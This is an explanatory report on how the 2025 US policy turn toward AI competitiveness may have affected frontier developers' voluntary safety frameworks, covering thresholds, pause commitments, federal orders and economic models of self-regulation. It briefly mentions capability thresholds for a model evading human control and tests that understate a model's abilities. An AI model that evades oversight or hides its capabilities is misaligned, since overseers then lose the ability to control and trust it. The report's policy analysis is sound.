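# The 2025 political turn from AI safety to competitiveness and its effect on company safety policies

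## What AI companies had promised on safety before 2025

Under President Biden, the United States government had pressed companies to find and manage the dangers of their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In January 2025, under President Trump, it began to put competitiveness, lighter rules and the race with China first. This political turn most directly affected the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nearly all of their safety promises had been voluntary, so the companies could withdraw them. It is hard to tell whether the political turn led them to do so, because they also had commercial and practical reasons to change their policies.

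Before 2025, AI companies made joint safety pledges at the invitation of governments. Individual companies also wrote their own safety policies, which were usually far more detailed.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They accepted the eight commitments in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to help outsiders report flaws and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The remaining commitments were to develop ways of marking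 AI-generated content, report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, study risks to society such as bias, and build systems that help with problems like cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies made the commitments in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, but Congress passed no law to replace the commitments, so by their own terms they still stood when he left office.

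The eight commitments set no level of danger at which a company had to hold a model back. A company that tested a model, found it dangerous and released it anyway would have kept its promise to test.

### How a safety framework works

Some companies wrote their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic (2026) later described the principle as an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company must bring in stricter protections. That level is called a capability threshold. The protections are called safeguards, and they limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model through measures such as filters,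 access limits and security controls. A company can make such a commitment without knowing when models will become dangerous.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, took effect on 15 October 2024 and was still in force at the end of the year. One of its thresholds was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given money and up to a year.

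A model that crossed this threshold needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which had two parts:

- The deployment standard dealt with misuse by the model's users. Anthropic had to build several layers of defence, monitor the system and repair breaches quickly. It also had to show, by setting testers to attack the system with realistic resources, that attackers were highly unlikely to draw out consistently the kind of information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe.
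- The security standard dealt with theft of the model weights. It covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, and left out state programmes that single out Anthropic. The company expected to need roughly 5 to 10% of its employees on security and related work.

Anthropic promised to run its full tests whenever a model had become notably more capable, which it defined as either a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or six months of accumulated refinements. It then had to make the case that the model was still well below the threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stricter safeguards.

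A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic made one that worked in stages. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a subject. If stopgaps failed, the company would withdraw the model from use or, where theft was the worry, delete the weights. For new models of equal or greater ability, it wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic considered the security standard enough for training to continue, even if the deployment standard had not been met. It expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

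### The three frameworks in force at the end of 2024

OpenAI published its own safety policy within three months of Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind did so within eight. Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy, which it had hoped would set off a "race to the top". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit METR, compares the three policies. The policies differed most in what they required at the highest level of danger each company had defined.

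Anthropic's most demanding threshold concerned AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or if it sped up progress so much that one year brought what had on average taken two. At that point, Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 security standard. It expected to also need protection against theft by states and a strong argument that the model was not pursuing harmful goals of its own, but it put off the details. It had not yet set thresholds for ASL-4, the next level. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined because it could not specify safeguards well for models several generations away.

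OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, once for the bare model and once with safeguards in place. It would release a model only if the grades with safeguards were medium or lower, and develop it further only if they were high or lower. Anthropic's weapons threshold falls roughly at OpenAI's "high". OpenAI defined its top level more fully. A model was "critical" for weapons if it could help anyone at all make a known weapon, help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process without a human.

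If a model reached "critical" without enough safeguards, OpenAI would have had to stop development, except for work that made the model safer. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not begin critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. This was in effect a commitment to pause, though the company called a pause "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". The chief executive, or someone he named, made the decision, and the board could reverse it. An internal Safety Advisory Group could make recommendations but could not block the decision.

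The Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2024), published on 17 May 2024, was the loosest of the three. It named seven thresholds, called critical capability levels, in four areas: autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and machine-learning research. The highest was a model that could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The framework also listed increasingly strict security measures, the strictest of which would let almost no one access a model's weights, and increasingly strict limits on use. But Google DeepMind had not yet decided which measures applied at which threshold, so the framework prescribed no particular safeguards even for the most dangerous model it described. Nor did it strictly require a pause. If a model came close to a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further work on hold "or implement additional protocols",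 such as more precise tests.

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described DeepMind's framework as exploratory and said the risks it addressed were beyond the capabilities of models at the time. One critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

All of these policies were meant to be revised, and the first revision, Anthropic's version 2.0, came in October 2024, under Biden and before the political turn. It added the threshold on AI research and stated more clearly how Anthropic would judge its safeguards. It also extended the interval for testing accumulated refinements from three months to six, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. A new footnote allowed for lower safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold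 without equivalent ones. Softer clauses that appeared after January 2025 are therefore weak evidence of political influence unless other evidence links them to it.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a second joint pledge, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which called for each company to have its own safety framework. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. British officials stressed in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the group included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates.

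Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, to explain how it had chosen them, and to check whether its models had crossed them. Each also promised to say in advance how it would keep risks below those thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below them. Meta and xAI, which had no framework, thus accepted the same general principle of pausing as Anthropic and OpenAI.

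Companies were due to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind replaced the first version of its framework on 4 February, days before the summit opened. Meta and xAI published their first frameworks that month, xAI's as a draft. The UK government was still adding signatories on 7 February.

The Seoul pledge let each company choose its own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" that included its home government "as appropriate". For American signatories that meant the US government, but the pledge came from a summit hosted by other countries and did not depend on who was president. A company could change its approach later if it told the public and gave its reasons. A company that weakened its framework without saying so would therefore have broken the pledge, even if the new text was defensible.

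### Commitments, practices and the law

No American law obliged a company to keep any of these promises. Biden's executive order placed some reporting duties on developers, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, test their models before release, but neither step gave the frameworks legal force. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* noted that the July 2023 pledges were unenforceable and added no new regulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) pointed out that a company that breaks a public promise may still face a case from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices.

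A company's safety commitments and its practices can also change independently. A commitment is a written promise about the future, such as a threshold, a pause or a date for publishing a test. A practice is a safeguard in use, such as a filter that runs on every question to a chatbot. A company can delete a commitment from its framework and leave the filter on, or keep every commitment but spend less time on tests before each release, which outsiders would find much harder to see.

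At the end of 2024, AI companies had promised much more than they were doing, partly by design, since an if-then rule requires little until a model crosses the threshold. All of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, the level below the one in the weapons example. At ASL-2, Anthropic trained models to refuse harmful requests, detected misuse automatically, paid outsiders who found ways around the protections, and had security that could probably stop most opportunistic thieves. For ASL-3, it had published what it called "non-binding descriptions" of its plans, which included classifiers, smaller models that scan questions and answers for dangerous content in real time. It turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, four months into the Trump administration.

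OpenAI's framework included a scorecard for reporting risk levels, but the published version was a template with "X%" where the results would go. Google DeepMind aimed to fully implement its framework by early 2025.

Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, an omission that can make a model look less capable than it is. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the numerical safety margin that the policy required. By Anthropic's own account, these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by allowing more time between rounds, and it dropped the margin because it believed the science of testing could not yet support one.

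## What changed in US federal policy during 2025

Before 2025, the closest the United States had come to imposing a legal safety duty on frontier developers was a reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind a company only when an agency uses a power that Congress has already granted. The next president can revoke it without Congress, as Trump did on his first day back in office.

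### What Executive Order 14110 required of developers

Most of Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) concerned the government itself. The law firm Baker McKenzie counted 150 requirements on more than 50 federal bodies in *AI tug-of-war*. Section 4.2 was the part that reached developers. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report to the government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

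Companies had to report on three things:

- Training: what they were doing or planning, and how they protected the work from sophisticated attackers.
- Model weights: who owned and held them, and how the company guarded them.
- Red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws: the results, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Companies were already testing for several of these dangers under their own safety frameworks.

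Biden also set interim thresholds in computing power, which a company can estimate before it starts training. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful they were. A cluster counted if its theoretical maximum speed was 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

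Section 4.2 did not require developers to run any test, meet any standard or withhold any model. A company that found its model dangerous would have had to tell the government, but could still have released it.

### The reporting rule that never took effect

The Commerce Department first gathered this information through a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024. Major developers and computing providers had answered it by that September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

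The proposal would have required a company to email the bureau every quarter if it planned to start a training run above 10^26 operations, or to acquire a large cluster, within six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the new reports would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

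Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explained why such a light duty mattered. A company that makes a voluntary promise decides what to share and when, but under the rule the bureau would have chosen the questions, and a company that refused to answer could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Prominent Republicans and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected to this use of the law, which the foundation regarded as an emergency statute. Bullock thought the objection was reasonable as policy but legally weak, because the statute defines national defence very broadly and presidents of both parties had used it for other purposes.

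At least in their public comments, the developers subject to mandatory reporting did not oppose it in principle. Anthropic asked for two reports a year instead of four and for more time to answer questions. OpenAI asked the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. According to Baker McKenzie, the bureau had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, so no developer had filed a report under one.

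### The two January orders

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the one on AI, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border, inflation and climate policy, but not AI, although the 2024 Republican platform had called Biden's AI order "dangerous".

The revocation ended the instruction to the Commerce Department, so the proposed rule no longer had an order to carry out. The bureau could still have sent companies another survey, because its authority under the Defense Production Act came from a 2012 order that Trump did not revoke.

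Three days later, the White House replaced Biden's order with *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". An accompanying fact sheet, quoted in Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*, described Biden's requirements as "unnecessarily burdensome". The new order placed no duty on any company. Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies that could not do this immediately were to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime. The exemptions were the most concrete part of the order for developers, since they covered any duty left over from Biden's. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

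Neither January order mentions China. In *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*, the law firm Quarles nevertheless inferred that competition with China appeared to have motivated the revocation, because some people in the technology industry had worried that Biden's obligations could stifle American innovation. The administration soon argued openly that competition with China justified its policy.

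### The AI Action Plan and the race with China

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The government's *AI Action Plan* web page justifies the race on the grounds that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain the economic and security benefits. The plan also has a heading on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. This framing makes it easy to treat any rule that slows American companies as helping China.

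The strength of that argument depends on how much a given rule would slow the companies. The reporting rule would have taken a handful of very large companies 5,000 hours a year in total, too little to decide a race. A rule that delayed the release of new models would slow them more. In May 2026 Trump withdrew a draft order that would reportedly have asked companies to share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. He had reportedly raised concerns that it would hinder American developers in competing with Chinese models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). He signed a voluntary order in June.

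Biden's officials had also cared about competing with other countries, but they saw competition as a reason to collect information about AI models, while the Trump administration treated reporting requirements as a burden. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its reporting rule, it argued that the defence industry had to adopt advanced AI to stay internationally competitive, and that the government therefore needed to know which models existed, how well companies protected them and whether they were reliable.

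The Trump administration did not always treat competition with China as a reason to remove rules. In Biden's last full week in office, his Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the weights of the most capable models. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that under Trump the department told its officials not to enforce the rule, which had a compliance date of 15 May 2025. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and, on the same day, warned companies about using Chinese AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models.

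The Action Plan was a set of policies for agencies to carry out. According to the entry for the *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the plan applies mainly to the government and not to the private sector. It therefore did not create new safety duties for developers or remove existing ones.

The plan also kept a good deal of model evaluation. One heading calls for the government to be "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models", and the next is about investing in biosecurity. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists an "AI evaluations ecosystem" among the measures for speeding up innovation, along with removing "red tape". AGORA also lists interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, among the plan's priorities.

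The administration objected to mandatory requirements and to what it called ideological bias, but it still wanted to know whether models could help an enemy. A company that cut its own tests for weapons or hacking ability in 2025 therefore could not accurately have claimed that the administration considered them unnecessary.

### Attempts to stop state AI laws

With no federal AI law, states had begun to write their own. The administration wanted preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. Only Congress can preempt state laws broadly, and in 2025 it declined twice. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Late in the year Congress also left preemption out of the annual defence bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation*.

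Trump turned to an executive order instead. A draft circulated on 19 November 2025, and he signed a similar version on 11 December. He justified the order in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by arguing that some state laws regulate beyond the state's own borders, and that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" might force AI models to give false results.

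An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump set several agencies to work on the problem:

- The Commerce Department was to identify the state laws the administration considered "onerous".
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers. The theory is that such changes would deceive consumers.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to the text published by the White House (2025).

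Law firms doubted that these steps would achieve much by themselves. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that the Commerce Department's list would not itself invalidate any law, since the Justice Department would have to sue and a court would have to grant an injunction. The firm adds that commentators regard the theory about deception as untested. Morrison Foerster (2025) considered the argument that states may not unduly restrict interstate trade, which courts have used to strike down strict state health and safety laws. The firm still found it uncertain to what extent existing state laws could be invalidated without new federal legislation.

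The theory about deception is aimed at laws against biased outputs and has little bearing on laws that make frontier developers publish safety frameworks. A federal disclosure standard could affect those laws directly. If the communications regulator adopted one, the administration would be creating a new reporting duty after dropping Biden's, though mainly to displace state laws. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House was still sending Congress recommendations for a single federal approach in March 2026. Developers ended 2025 with their state obligations intact, but with reason to wonder how long these would last.

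### What survived the revocation

Much of what agencies had produced under Biden's order remained in use. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the revocation did not directly cancel NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. The guidance was voluntary, but many companies used it as a benchmark. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the completed work would probably stay unless agencies replaced it.

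The January orders did not name the US AI Safety Institute. Baker McKenzie thought the new policy might limit its work or even end it. The institute continued, and the administration renamed it in June 2025.

Davis Polk reminded its clients that general laws on discrimination, employment and consumer protection still applied to AI. The Federal Trade Commission could therefore still act against companies that broke public promises, but Baker McKenzie expected less aggressive enforcement under the commission's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. He had criticised cases brought against AI products merely because the products could deceive people.

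Another legal power outlived the order. Biden had relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the emergency remained in effect.

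### Which duties developers lost in January 2025

Early accounts disagreed about how much Trump's revocation of Biden's AI executive order had ended. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements. Davis Polk wrote that it nullified the duty to report safety-test results. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, wrote that it reversed the government's infrastructure for testing frontier models.

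Baker McKenzie's more detailed account suggests a smaller immediate loss. The order was addressed mostly to agencies, the guidance was voluntary, and the reporting rule was only a proposal. By January 2025, developers had answered one mandatory survey but had not begun the regular reporting that the bureau would have required once it finished the rule.

Under the proposed rule, officials could have asked companies each quarter what they had tested and found, and compared their answers over time to spot cuts to testing that outsiders would miss. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told the IAPP that he expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause their adoption of safety measures.

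Biden's executive order on AI had never required developers to set capability thresholds, turn on safeguards or pause training, so its revocation on 20 January 2025 did not free them from any legal duty to keep their promises on these measures.

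## How a change of government can reach a company's voluntary safety policy

Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order left companies' voluntary promises in place. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) makes this point about the 2023 pledges. Any developer that loosened its safety policy in 2025 therefore did so by choice, and the federal government could have influenced that choice only by changing what the company stood to gain or lose.

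Economists and management scholars have studied voluntary rules in other industries, mostly polluting ones, where firms often adopted them to forestall regulation. If AI developers had the same motive, a government that stops threatening to regulate can weaken their safety promises without asking companies to drop them.

### Why firms adopt rules that no law requires

People who want a new law have to organise and lobby for it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) showed how a firm can use this to avoid regulation. If the firm cleans up voluntarily, consumers gain less from a law, and a campaign may no longer be worth the trouble. The firm pays for some restraint and avoids a rule that could have cost it more. The paper also found that firms released smaller amounts of toxic chemicals as conservation groups gained members, which it took as a sign that regulation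 was becoming more likely. The sign is imperfect, since members also buy products and sit on juries, so some firms may have worried more about sales or lawsuits.

The threat can also come from a regulator. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a polluter and a regulator who can reach a voluntary agreement under the threat of legislation. The polluter takes part to avoid a law, which can cost it more because it leaves less freedom over how to comply.

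This strategy works only if voluntary measures satisfy the people who would otherwise demand a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. A company can therefore reduce pressure for strict regulation by making an undemanding promise, especially if the rest of its industry joins in.

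AI developers may have had motives other than preventing regulation. Anthropic hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy would inform later AI laws. But that hope also depends on the government being willing to regulate. If no law is coming, a company that wants its own rules to become law for everyone loses a reason to keep them.

### What Responsible Care changed

Firms may adopt a voluntary code without changing how they operate. King and Lenox tested this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* by studying Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's main trade association launched in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Some people argue that the industry acted to head off a wave of regulation,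 according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. According to Nash, who studied environmental codes, trade associations have adopted them only in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each firm set its own targets and reported its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the reports. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

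AI companies chose their own thresholds when they made their safety promises at the Seoul summit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the companies' own reports, which no outside body verifies, as the public's only way to hold them to account.

King and Lenox used government records from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than they estimated was normal for its size and line of business. They found that firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were large firms and firms with well-known names.

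Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms and between plants, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, so King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that membership made firms worse, but they were more confident that it had not made them better.

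The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted critics' attention to the firms outside it. They also warn that their models explain little of the variation between firms, and that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported emissions more carefully.

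The American nuclear power industry's own safety institute had a better record than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program. Nuclear power had fewer companies and less competition, and it had a government regulator, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave its own assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and audits. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete hard, and no American regulator can order them to withdraw a model.

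Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, also concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties. Organisations with poor records of obeying the law were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves.

The chemical industry is an imperfect guide to AI. A plant's emissions can be measured, and the government collected the figures every year. Outsiders have no comparable yearly data on how well a developer tests its models or protects their weights. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is probably one of them.

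### A condition for keeping a promise

The same reasoning fits into a short formula. Suppose a company considers only its own interests. It will keep a costly promise if

**p × R + b > c**

where:

- **p** is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the government will impose a mandatory rule if the company drops the promise.
- **R** is what that rule would cost the company.
- **b** is everything else the company gains by keeping the promise, such as customers' trust, protection from lawsuits and compliance with laws outside Washington's control.
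- **c** is the cost of keeping the promise, such as staff, computing power and sales lost to delay.

Multiplying p by R gives the expected cost of regulation, which the company avoids by keeping its word. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) describes both gains on the left-hand side. A voluntary agreement can improve a firm's reputation and raise demand for its products, and it can save the firm money, for instance by avoiding regulation.

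Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety promise costs a company 10 (c = 10), a mandatory rule would cost it 100 (R = 100), and the promise has no benefit beyond avoiding the rule (b = 0). If the chance of a rule is 0.3, the promise saves the company an expected 30 and is worth keeping. If an election cuts the chance to 0.05, the expected saving falls to 5 and the company drops the promise. If customers and foreign laws add a benefit of 8, the total is 13 and the company keeps the promise even after the election.

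| | p | R | b | p × R + b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the election | 0.30 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 10 | Keep |
| After the election | 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Drop |
| After the election, with other benefits | 0.05 | 100 | 8 | 13 | 10 | Keep |

The example assumes that a company can prevent regulation entirely by keeping its promise, which is unlikely when several companies share an industry. If one company's good behaviour only cuts the chance of a rule from 0.30 to 0.25, it saves 5, and the promise is not worth its cost even though regulation remains quite likely. Each company would then prefer to leave such promises to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2000) found in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that some firms still have an incentive to take part when the government threatens the whole industry with a tax. This could explain why some AI companies keep strict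 policies while others do little, even if all face the same government.

b also depends on the promise. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes it harder to go without one. But as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes, the Californian law deals with reporting and gives nobody authority over a model's release. A company might therefore keep publishing a framework after removing a pause commitment from it.

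A company can only guess at p, and managers who believe in a safeguard may keep it even when it loses the company money. The formula is most useful for distinguishing a fall in the threat of regulation from a rise in the cost of keeping the promise, since either could lead a company to soften its policy.

### Four explanations for softer policies

A change of government can weaken companies' voluntary safety policies by reducing the threat of regulation. In 2025 the federal government dropped a planned reporting rule and tried to override state laws, which made mandatory rules less likely at both levels. Any federal rule that did come would probably have been lighter. Venkatasubramanian's forecast that companies would put off safety measures fits this explanation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists "an anti-regulatory political climate" among the reasons for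 rewriting the policy.

This explanation works only if developers saw a substantial chance of binding rules before Trump took office. They may not have, since the law had required little of them under Biden. If they already thought such rules were unlikely, the political turn could have lowered their estimate only slightly.

**Commercial rivalry would have led to the same result anyway.** A developer that pauses alone loses customers, staff and investment, but removes only part of the danger because its rivals continue to build equally dangerous models. In the invented example, if competition raised the cost of the promise from 10 to 35, the company would drop it even if the chance of regulation stayed at 0.3. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, identify this problem as Anthropic's main justification for its 2026 changes and consider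 the problem real. The British newspaper City AM took a similar view in *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

The effects of rivalry and politics are hard to separate, because a rule that bound every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. A government that rules out regulation therefore leaves companies more exposed to competition. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation. Anyone claiming that rivalry would have softened the policies anyway would have to show that such a rule was unlikely under another president too.

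**The thresholds proved unworkable.** Companies wrote their thresholds before the models existed, and some of the safeguards they promised may be more than any single company can deliver. Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, makes this case most fully, and Williams and Freund cite his view that the strongest protection against theft of model weights is not currently possible. They add that if crossing a threshold requires very costly safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it.

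Critics can reply that a safeguard may be impossible only because of how fast the company wants to release models. A company willing to pause for two years could meet requirements that a company releasing a model every few months could not. In that case the difficulty comes partly from what the company would lose by slowing down, and much of that loss would be due to competition.

One view is that company safety policies have not softened overall. A company can weaken one passage of its framework, strengthen another and keep its safeguards running. Since Anthropic published its policy in 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, so the industry as a whole has made more promises. Williams and Freund, who come closest to this view, found that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards in 2026 and added regular reports on risk. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic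 had always warned that it might revise key commitments if its rivals did not make similar ones, which suggests that the old promises were weaker than many readers had thought.

Williams and Freund do conclude, however, that Anthropic weakened its commitments on future security and that, without its pause commitment, it is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Whether a policy has softened overall depends on how much weight one gives to promises about future models.

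### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about when companies soften their policies, what reasons they give and which of them change most.

| Explanation | Timing | Stated reasons | Differences between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics removed the threat | After the November 2024 election, with some reversal if Washington starts to regulate again | The political climate, or no reason at all | Companies with little exposure to European or state law soften most |
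| Commercial rivalry | When a rival catches up or releases a comparable model, whoever is president | Rivals' weaker safeguards | Companies in the closest competition soften most |
| Unworkable thresholds | When models approach a threshold | Unclear test results, or safeguards that the company cannot build | Companies with the most capable models and the most specific promises revise first |
| No net softening | No cluster after the election, with looser and stricter changes appearing together | Clearer wording, or one measure in place of another | No consistent pattern, and safeguards in use stay in place |

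The timing of a policy revision will rarely be enough to show whether politics caused it. Models became much more capable in 2025, competition was intense and the government changed, so any of these could explain a revision that year. Changes made outside that period are more informative. Anthropic added its footnote about rivals in October 2024, before the election, which fits competition better than politics. If a company restored a promise in 2026, when Washington returned to model testing, that would support the political explanation, particularly if its competitors had not become more cautious.

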